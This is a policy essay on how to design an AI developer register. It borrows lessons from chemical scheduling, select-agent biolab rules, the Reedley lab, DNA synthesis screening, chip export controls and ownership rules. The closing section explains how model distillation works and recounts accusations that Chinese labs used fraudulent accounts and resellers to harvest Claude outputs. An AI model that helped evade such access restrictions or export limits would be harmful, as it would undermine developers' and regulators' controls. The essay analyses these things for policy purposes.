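For most of its history, the international system for controlling drug ingredients worked mainly by naming individual chemicals. In March 2024 the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to add groups of closely related chemicals to the list, so that producers could not switch to a relative that was not yet listed. US law took a similar step with finished drugs in 2018, when it began treating the close relatives of fentanyl as a class. The measure was temporary until Congress made it permanent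 in 2025.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had used this method since the 1990s. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, from India's National Authority, explains that the convention's schedules contain generic entries as well as specific ones. A generic entry covers every chemical with a particular feature, whatever its other features, including chemicals that nobody has made yet.

Listing chemicals by family also covers thousands that nobody has ever misused. A company that sells a harmless additive may not know that its product belongs to a listed family until a chemist checks, and customs officers cannot tell from the trade name. If every chemical in a family brings forms, permits and delays, most of the burden falls on honest manufacturers and their customers.

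The Convention reduces that burden in several ways. The chemicals in its broadest Schedule 2 family have a threshold of one tonne, not one kilogram, and the treaty exempts one insecticide by name. Mixtures containing only a little of a listed chemical usually need no declaration, unless the chemical is easy enough to recover, and the total large enough, to pose a risk. The UN's 2024 additions mostly avoided the problem, because the chemicals in those groups had little or no legitimate trade. Regulators could not avoid it with pseudoephedrine, because millions of people buy it for a blocked nose.

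## Registering holders and giving sellers duties: biotech laboratories

Most rules on chemicals exempt small amounts, but a laboratory with one live sample of a bacterium can grow as much of it as it needs. US law therefore sets no minimum for the most dangerous germs. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers an organism on the official list must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Department of Agriculture. A one-person company has the same duty as a large university, whoever pays for the research. AI models are more like bacteria than chemicals, since anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.

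### Any amount of a listed organism

The list for human health, in eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, has 36 entries, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacterium that causes plague, and ricin, a poison from castor beans. The rules also apply to genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and to genetically modified listed organisms. A laboratory can ask officials to exclude a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anyone restores its virulence.

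This registration works like a licence, because officials must approve an application before the laboratory may hold anything on the list, and the FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, 230 organisations were registered at the end of that year, four more than a year earlier, and 8,902 people had approval to handle the material. That year the FBI's checks identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, and officials carried out 196 inspections. Officials could hardly give the same attention to the 25,000 or more money services businesses on FinCEN's register.

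A laboratory that supplies listed organisms must also get approval for each transfer and may send them only to registered recipients, so an unregistered buyer has no lawful source. Officials approved 231 transfers in 2024.

A possession rule depends on holders knowing what they have. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox virus that had apparently been there since the 1950s, although only two laboratories in the world are supposed to have any. Since 2003, US officials have learned of at least 100 discoveries of listed agents or toxins at places not registered to hold them. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) would add a duty to report such discoveries.

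The problem would be worse for AI, because a laboratory test of a vial is much more conclusive than a test of a model's abilities, and officials have no agreed list of dangerous models.

### Small amounts of toxin

Toxins do not reproduce, so the rules exempt small stocks of them. The limits range from 1 milligram for botulinum neurotoxins to 10,000 milligrams for T-2 toxin, a poison that some moulds make. Each limit applies to the total that one principal investigator controls "at any time". The eCFR defines a principal investigator as the one individual in charge of a research project. An investigator who keeps a toxin in three freezers, or buys it in several small orders, must count all of it. The same limits apply to vets, manufacturers, distributors and doctors who treat patients.

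The rule counts each investigator's stock separately, so a university may have several exempt researchers and no registration. REACH treats sister companies in much the same way. The toxin rule presumably does this because many biologists use these toxins as ordinary tools, for example to study nerves, and a university-wide limit would force large institutions to register over many tiny stocks.

The exemption is safer because it comes with conditions. Before passing on any toxin, an exempt holder must check who the recipient is and what legitimate need they claim, and record both, along with the amount and the recipient's contact details. Officials can inspect these records without warning. The holder must also tell the CDC about any suspicious activity or suspected violation. A holder who ignores the conditions loses the exemption, and knowingly possessing a listed toxin without a required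 registration is a federal crime.

Small holders therefore don't have to register, but they must watch the people they supply. But each keeps its own records, and nobody adds these up unless officials ask for them. An AI law could likewise exempt small developers on condition that they check anyone they give a model's weights to. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download could not meet that condition.

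### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a California farming town of 26,000 people, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that had been vacant for over a decade. Inside she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. The main official account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China. Local officials said the FBI closed its investigation about two months later because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction. The officials then spent months asking the CDC for help, and got it only after their member of Congress stepped in.

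CDC staff visited in May 2023 and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. None of these is a select agent, so nothing on the list required the laboratory to register with the federal programme. But the CDC relied on the labels and tested nothing. Local officials later reported a refrigerator marked "Ebola". Many vials had no label or a coded one, and nobody can now identify their contents.

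The committee concluded that the United States had no system for monitoring such laboratories, so no official was in a position to notice this one. The select agent programme covers only the agents on its list, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* confirms that no broader federal law sets laboratory safety rules with enforceable penalties. Most other federal policies are tied to public funding. The Department of Health and Human Services can refuse to fund an experiment that is too dangerous, as GAO explains, but a private company that doesn't apply for a grant never faces that review.

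The committee also criticised the sellers. Respected American laboratories supplied some of the pathogens, apparently without vetting the buyer, which was little more than a corporate filing and a website. The committee pointed out that customers must show identification and sign a log to buy cold medicine, but not to buy a pathogen outside the select agent list.

The CDC rejected much of this. It told Newsweek that the committee was wrong to say it had ignored local requests, and that it had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. An outsider cannot settle the first point. If the CDC is right about the second, the gap was wider than the committee thought, because the agency most able to recognise the danger lacked the power to act alone.

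### Would registration have caught it?

A duty to register that fell on the operator alone would probably not have worked against Jia Bei Zhu, a fugitive from Canada who used a false name. His companies already lacked the laboratory licence and medical waste registration that the state required, and he would most likely have ignored another requirement. His suppliers were established businesses with much more to lose by breaking the law. A duty to verify buyers would have given them a reason to ask questions and given officials a record to search. It would not have covered everything in the freezers, because some handwritten labels suggest that Zhu had samples from as early as 2009 and may have brought them from Canada.

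His prosecution did little to fill the gap, because no conviction concerned the pathogens. In May 2026 a jury found him guilty of conspiracy, selling more than a million false COVID-19 tests and lying to the Food and Drug Administration, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). The court postponed his sentencing again in October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). Earlier in 2026 authorities had linked the Reedley operation to a second laboratory, in a house in Las Vegas.

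Another 2026 case suggests that a private laboratory should not be assumed to be dangerous. Hazardous-materials crews twice went to homes in Irvine, California, where an 18-year-old university graduate was doing independent cancer research. In *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*, Silva (2026) quotes the family's lawyer calling the incident a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. Chemicals differ from pathogens, but with a short registration form on file, the crews might have known whom to call first.

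One possible response is to add more germs to the select agent list, because common germs can do real harm. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon sickened more than 700 people with salmonella it had bought from an American laboratory, and salmonella is not on the list. But hospitals, universities and food companies handle salmonella and tuberculosis every day, so adding them would bring thousands of laboratories into a system built for 230.

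A bill in Congress, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act (H.R. 5747), would instead put the duty on distributors of highly dangerous pathogens. According to its supporters' *Letter Calling for an Hearing on H.R.5747* (2026), distributors would have to keep logbooks, verify each buyer's identity and intended use, and let federal officials review the records. The bill would leave out the common germs that made up most of the Reedley inventory unless officials defined "highly pathogenic" broadly. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January 2027 if it has not passed.

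Drafters of AI rules should be especially wary of tying those rules to public funding. Congressional Research Service (2025) describes overlapping biology policies, some of which apply only to federally funded work. Those policies still cover a great deal of biology because the government funds so much of it. Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI development, so a similar condition there would miss almost all frontier developers.

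### Companies that make DNA to order

Biologists can also order DNA by sending a genetic sequence as text to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Most orders are for harmless work on medicines, crops or enzymes. But scientists can reconstruct some viruses from their genetic sequences, so a register of people who hold samples is no longer enough. Sellers also have to check what customers are ordering.

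Sellers compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and they check who the customer is. Neither check is much use alone, because a vaccine developer has good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus and a stranger with no institution may not. When a sequence matches, staff ask about the customer's work before deciding whether to ship. The seller is better placed to do this than any official, since it sees the buyer and the order together before the product exists.

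The largest companies have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which estimates that its members have about 80 percent of world capacity. Investigating matches requires skilled staff, so a company outside the group can charge less by not screening, and buyers who want to avoid scrutiny have a reason to prefer it. Many in the industry therefore support a legal requirement, which would impose the same expense on their competitors.

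Even if a law covered every seller, no seller could see what a customer had ordered elsewhere, and orders that look harmless separately may not be harmless together. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for sellers to share data on customers who might be fraudulent or malicious. The tracking system for pseudoephedrine shows that competing shops can share customer data, but those shops shared only names and amounts. A DNA order may reveal a company's next product, so a shared system would have to check orders without disclosing them to rivals. Like the pseudoephedrine system, it could also miss several people buying for the same laboratory.

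The rules that exist or that legislators have proposed differ mostly in whom they bind:

| Place | Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Select agent rules, as applied to genetic material | In force | Everyone, but only for listed viruses and toxins |
| US | Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (2024) | Under revision since a May 2025 executive order | Buyers with federal research money |
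| US | Senate bill S.3741 | In committee in April 2026 | Sellers |
| UK | Screening guidance (October 2024) | Voluntary | Nobody, though it advises both sellers and buyers |
| EU | European Biotech Act | Proposed by the Commission in December 2025 | Sellers of certain products, once the Parliament and member states agree |

The 2024 American framework puts the duty on the buyer. A university with federal grants must order from a company that screens, while a privately funded laboratory can order from anyone, which is the same gap as in Reedley. President Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The order also asked them for a strategy for screening orders made without federal funding, and for proposed legislation if they lacked the power to act. Governments were still changing these rules in 2026, so a drafter should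 check the status of each before borrowing from it.

### When a duty on sellers works

The case for supplier duties is strongest when a few businesses sell something that users need and cannot make themselves. Officials then have few companies to inspect. The companies already know their customers, and they expect to stay in business, so they want to avoid fines and keep their licences. The duty also reaches users who would never register themselves.

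Sellers lose a sale when they refuse an order, so a law that requires them to check customers needs a penalty for failing to do so. It should also protect sellers who report a customer in good faith and turn out to be mistaken, as US law has done for decades for banks that report suspicious transactions. Refusing an order can deprive investigators of a lead, as it did with cold medicine, but a pathogen is harder to recover than a box of tablets. The law should therefore probably require these sellers both to refuse a suspicious order and to report it.

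The arrangement weakens when customers can make the product themselves. Laboratories can already buy benchtop machines that print DNA. The manufacturer knows who bought the machine but may never learn what the buyer makes with it. Both the 2024 American framework and the British guidance ask manufacturers to check their customers too, and a manufacturer can build sequence screening into the machine. But a machine lasts for years and can pass to an owner the manufacturer never checked.

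Second-hand sales are hard to control even when the seller is a government. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, found that the US health and agriculture departments had sold 1,316 pieces of surplus laboratory equipment in four years. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers subject to export controls because certain countries could use them for biological weapons or military advantage, and some of the buyers appeared to be resellers. The departments had not told the agency that manages federal property that the nine items were on the control list, partly because the agency's computer system had no standard place to record this. They also had not assessed whether selling the equipment posed a biosecurity risk. The nine items were a small share of the sales, and GAO did not find that anyone had misused them. But a small university selling an old machine online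 would probably do worse than these departments, which had experts and written procedures.

A drafter can put the duty on sellers of the supplies that users must keep buying. A DNA printer regularly needs special chemicals, and if only a few companies make them, those companies can notice an unusual customer long after the machine has been resold. This stops working once the chemicals are as easy to get as the machines.

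AI has suppliers of this kind too. Few companies can rent out enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations, so cloud providers are in roughly the position DNA sellers held before labs could make DNA on benchtop machines. A provider can easily spot an order that large by its size. It can't spot a dangerous run of 10^24 operations that way, and a firm may be able to do such a run on machines it already owns. Companies that sell access to their models are also suppliers, and they may notice a customer collecting outputs to train a copy.

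Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any website can host them and any user can pass them on, so a duty to check recipients would be hard to place on anyone. Before publication, only the developer has the weights and can decide who gets them, as a laboratory does with a vial of plague bacteria. The duty would therefore have to apply at that stage.

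## Looking through ownership and product design: export control

US export control uses both designs that the drafter of an AI register has to choose between. Weapons makers must register, however few weapons they make. Sellers of computers and chips need permission only for products above a performance limit, and only for some destinations. Officials have changed those limits many times, often because buyers or manufacturers could get similar performance from products below the limits.

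### Arms makers: one occasion is enough

The State Department requires anyone in the United States to register if they are in the business of making, exporting or temporarily importing "defense articles", or of supplying defence services. Doing any of these things once is enough to count, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw. Manufacturers must register even if they never export, so an Ohio machine shop that makes one batch of missile parts for a local customer has the same duty to register as Lockheed Martin.

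eCFR's *Registration* sets out the filing rules. A senior officer must sign the form and certify whether the company or its leaders have ever faced charges under certain criminal laws. A company under foreign ownership or control must name the people who ultimately own or control it. Registrants renew every year, and a company that lets its registration lapse and later registers again must pay the fees for any time it kept operating. The rules also forbid registrants to set up new companies to reduce their fees. An AI rule could use almost the same wording to forbid setting up new companies to stay below the registration threshold.

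A register with no minimum size works for arms because the government publishes a list of what counts as a defence article. Some entries are hard to interpret, but the maker of a missile part can usually tell from the customer's drawings what the part is for. No such list exists for AI models. The arms rules also exempt people who build articles only for experiments or research. Rules for AI should not copy that exemption, because a lab's most capable model may be one that only its own researchers use.

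### Supercomputers: limits on a single machine

Computers have far more civilian buyers than missiles do, so the Commerce Department controlled only the fastest ones. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required an export licence above a limit. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gave Congress a history of the limits. The table's figures from 1996 onward apply to countries such as China, Russia and India.

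| Date announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 limit.

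Faster chips explain much of the increase, but the limit also applied to each machine separately, and buyers could link ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on a single problem. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on open sale, two and a half times the limit President Clinton had announced in August. A research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the limit, had a cluster. GAO called the control system ineffective.

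The measure was also out of date. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and left out, for example, how quickly memory could supply data, so a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Government and industry experts had examined three replacements, none of which dealt with clusters. The countries that coordinate these controls agreed on a new measure in December 2005.

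Buyers could also make some machines faster after delivery by adding processors, without the manufacturer's help or knowledge. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) raised this possibility, though the agencies GAO asked had no evidence that any country of concern had done so in breach of the rules. One suggested remedy was to rate each machine by the highest speed it could reach with upgrades, instead of its speed when sold.

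Officials disagreed about how well clusters of linked computers could replace a single powerful machine. The State Department argued in 2002 that controls on single machines no longer worked because countries could link computers together. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single powerful machine. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would otherwise do. The limit therefore probably still forced some buyers to use more time and skill, but nobody measured how much.

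New York's compute threshold for AI avoids the clustering problem because it counts all the operations that went into a model, however many machines did the work. A more useful warning is how officials justified raising the old limits. A 1997 law required the President to explain each increase to Congress, covering the machines available from other countries, all potential military uses and the effect on national security. The August 2000 explanation covered 22 of the 172 known military uses.

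Officials justified the 2002 increase in the limit by predicting that fast 32-processor servers would be widely available by early that year, and they named ten companies. When GAO contacted the companies for its report *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. The officials had taken the forecast from the computer industry, which wanted the limit raised. Congress had required GAO to assess each change, but GAO published its findings in August 2002, about five months after the increase took effect. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require published reasons for changing its thresholds. A drafter who copies that clause should also name an outside body to check the reasons, and perhaps delay the change until that body has reported.

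### Nvidia's slower chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This time the rule accounted for links between chips, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip needed a licence only if it met two tests, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, summarised as both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

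Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. The company then produced the A800, a version for China that exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported. It later made a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. Nvidia could legally sell both in China without a licence. SemiAnalysis judged that they performed almost identically to the originals in real AI work and reported that hundreds of thousands had gone to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

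BIS took a year to close the gap. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer test and relied on two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The A100, with an area of about 826 square millimetres, has a density of 6.04. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) points out that 5.92 is just below the A100's density.

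BIS added a density threshold to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips. Suppose a designer replaces a chip of 800 square millimetres and a TPP of 5,000 with two chips half its size, each with a TPP of 2,500. Neither reaches the TPP threshold of 4,800, but each still has a density of 6.25, so both need a licence. Spreading a TPP of 2,500 over the full 800 square millimetres would reduce the density to about 3.1. That chip would be expensive for its performance, and the exporter would still have to notify BIS before sending it to China.

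Under an aggregation rule, officials add up the TPP of all the chips on a circuit board before applying the limits, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Four chips with a TPP of 1,500 each therefore count as one device with a TPP of 6,000. Officials do not add up chips on separate boards, so a buyer can still link many weak ones, as buyers did in the 1990s. But this takes more chips and more electricity than using stronger ones.

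The new measures would also have covered many powerful chips for video games. BIS excluded chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800, and required only notice for those at or above it. The exclusion depends partly on how a company markets its chips, which is easier to change than their design.

The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 officials told Nvidia that the restrictions on several of its chips, including the A800 and H800, applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). Advance notice of an export control gives buyers time to stock up. An AI register can have a longer notice period because developers can keep working while they fill in the form.

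### Measuring what is costly to change

The transfer rate was a poor measure because Nvidia could cut it by a third and still have a product that customers wanted. Cutting the TPP, by contrast, reduces the computing that customers pay for. A drafter can test any proposed trigger by asking how much a company would lose by moving just below the threshold. Training compute passes this test for a developer that would have to cut its training sharply, but not for one that can train just below the threshold or copy another model's abilities.

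Even with a good measure, companies can keep redesigning products to stay below the limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for one of the 2023 rule's notification tests. It had less computing power than the H100 but faster memory, which helps when running a trained model. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, and the policy on selling such chips to China has changed more than once since. Officials therefore need a way to add a product by name when it stays below the limits but still has the capability that concerns them.

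In 2022, BIS required a licence only for chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia needed to change only one feature to avoid needing one. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips that met either of two tests. Like the 2022 rule, New York's law covers only AI developers that meet both its compute and revenue tests.

### Looking through ownership

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all US goods without a licence. Until September 2025 the list covered only the organisations it named. Thompson Hine (2025), a law firm, explains that an unlisted affiliate could buy these goods even if it had close corporate and financial ties to a listed company, which left room for diversion.

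The Affiliates Rule, which BIS (2025) issued that month, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more organisations on the list. For example, if one listed company owns 30 percent of a trading firm in Singapore and another owns 20 percent, the firm faces the same restrictions because the stakes add up to 50 percent. If the second stake were 19 percent, the rule would not cover the firm. The test in New York's AI Act is instead whether one company controls another, and the Act has no rule for adding up several owners' stakes.

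If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the whole firm, even when the owner subject to them holds only 1 percent, as in an example on Mondaq. A listed owner's stake is still a warning sign below 50 percent, and a seller who knows that a customer has a listed owner must find out how large the stake is. This is a heavy burden because many countries do not publish who owns private companies.

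The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). As of December 2026, the Entity List therefore no longer automatically covers affiliates, but the rule will return in January unless BIS acts. The rule's short time in force is weak evidence of how well it would work, since the government suspended it for diplomatic reasons.

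The 2023 chip rule looks through ownership in a simpler way, based on where a buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If that is China or another country under a US arms embargo, the most powerful chips need a licence for delivery anywhere in the world. CSET gives the example of a German subsidiary of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Officials do not have to list the subsidiary or calculate ownership percentages. The weakness is that a company can move its headquarters, or a founder can start a new company elsewhere.

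For an AI register, the 50 percent test would be clearer than New York's undefined "control", but an owner could avoid it by holding 49 percent. Arms registration uses both tests, so a filing may include subsidiaries in which the registrant holds more than half of the votes or which it otherwise controls. The arms rules also presume that a company is under foreign control if foreigners hold 25 percent of the votes, unless one American holds at least as much. A similar presumption would help with the shareholder who owns 30 percent of an AI lab and has a board seat, because New York would assume control unless the shareholder showed otherwise.

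### American parts in foreign products

US export rules can apply to foreign-made products that contain American parts. To avoid covering every such product, the rules usually ignore a small share of American content, known as the *de minimis* level. For most destinations, a foreign product is outside the rules if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few countries under much stricter sanctions, such as Iran.

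Suppose a Malaysian company sells a machine for $10,000 that contains $2,000 of controlled American parts. The American share is 20 percent, so the company can ship the machine to Vietnam without applying to BIS, but not to Iran. If it cuts the price to $7,000 and uses the same parts, the share rises to about 29 percent and the US rules also cover shipments to Vietnam.

Now suppose the company replaces the American parts with an advanced AI chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American equipment. The American share of the machine is now zero, but a second provision, the foreign direct product rule, still covers the chip because it was made with American technology. Under that rule, a Taiwanese factory may need a US licence to make a powerful chip for a Chinese designer that used American design software, even if the finished chip contains nothing from the United States.

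BIS can also remove the minimum share. A November 2026 rule on access to data centres does so for the goods it covers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For AI models, asking how a product was made is more promising than measuring what it contains. A distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights, so a test of its contents could find nothing from the original. But officials would find it much harder to trace how a model was made than how a chip was made, because chip factories use a small number of specialised machines from known suppliers, while tracing a model would mean establishing which model's outputs its developer had trained on.

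### Small orders and many buyers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. An exception for small orders would have let each buyer outside the countries under arms embargo receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a university or start-up could have bought roughly 1,700 a year without applying to BIS, which would have kept the number of applications down.

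The exception counted each buyer separately. Ten companies could receive 17,000 H100s between them, and if they had no common owner, ownership records would not connect them. Buyers of cold medicine got around the monthly purchase limit in the same way. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering an allowance of about 500 H100s. At that level, 17,000 chips would need 34 buyers instead of ten, which is harder to arrange but still feasible. This became moot the next month, when BIS said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

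Chips were already reaching China through intermediaries in other countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had entered China in three months. Both figures are rough because smuggling is hidden. If the middle estimate is right and the chips were all H100s, about 82 buyers could have bought them all with one year's allowance each.

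Lowering the allowance would help less than finding out who receives the chips after the first sale. GAO's 1998 report found the same problem with supercomputers. One manufacturer reported a reseller as the final customer, and another recorded the purpose of several overseas sales as "resale". A third required its resellers by contract to identify the final users and obtain statements from them. A duty on suppliers of computing power should make that contract term compulsory and combine all orders that end up with the same user.

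Someone still has to check the statements. Officials were supposed to visit exported supercomputers in countries such as China, but by January 2002 they were about 700 visits behind, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. China allowed no visits until 1998. An inspector could confirm that a machine was still where the exporter had sent it, but scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what the machine was doing.

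## Covering models trained by distillation

Chip exports leave shipping records that officials can follow. A company that copies an AI model by distillation leaves much less evidence, because it collects only a large number of answers from the stronger model.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer starts with a "student" model that already handles language reasonably well, either its own or an open-weight one. The developer writes questions about the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty software, and sends them to a stronger "teacher" model. It keeps the good answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if available, and trains the student to produce the same text. With enough examples, the student can usually handle similar questions that the teacher never answered.

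The developer can also have the teacher score many attempts by the student at the same problem, then train the student to repeat the attempts that scored well.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that leading laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distil somebody else's model without permission.

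Some of the clearest measurements come from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1. It released R1 in January 2025 and used 800,000 examples from it to train much smaller models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, compared with R1's 671 billion. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without a teacher.

| Model | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
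|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

Teaching a narrower skill can take far fewer examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. They trained a Qwen model of the same size on these examples for 26 minutes with 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. At their rated speed, the chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time, about one four-millionth of New York's threshold. Renting the chips for the training run would have cost less than $50.

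These figures leave out what Alibaba had already spent on training Qwen. Distillation cheaply improves a model that is already capable, but it does not create one from scratch, and a very small student gains much less. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved only 29 percent of the AIME problems. Copies may also be weaker than they look on tasks their training examples did not cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT impressed human raters with their style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on such tasks.

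### The 2026 accusations

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, does not sell Claude in China. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of getting access through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It later accused others, including the technology company Alibaba.

| Laboratory | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges with Claude |
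|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so they should not be added together. The earlier count, from a letter to US lawmakers that Lawfare summarised, covers more than 25,000 accounts. The later one covers about 3,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The average was roughly 1,150 exchanges per account in the first count and 43,000 in the second, so a rule based only on large numbers of accounts would have missed the bigger operation.

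Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese laboratories. Two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, according to *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Now財經台. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days.

OpenAI similarly complained to the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, Just Security reported. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies the advisory accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the models they copied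 from included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

In July the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) points out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, which is consistent with the charge but does not prove it.

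The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. China's commerce ministry said in September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and politicised a normal industry technique. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

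Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's server records, and the company has a commercial interest in the matter. It also uses the findings to argue for chip export controls it already supported. But the evidence it described in February is specific. Anthropic said it matched network addresses and payment patterns, traced some accounts to named DeepSeek researchers, and in some cases had confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. The agencies' advisory makes it hard to dismiss all of the allegations as one company's complaint.

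### Does distillation explain the rivals' progress?

The American agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on copying. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) made the related argument that Chinese developers can lock in the gains from each new generation of American models they distil.

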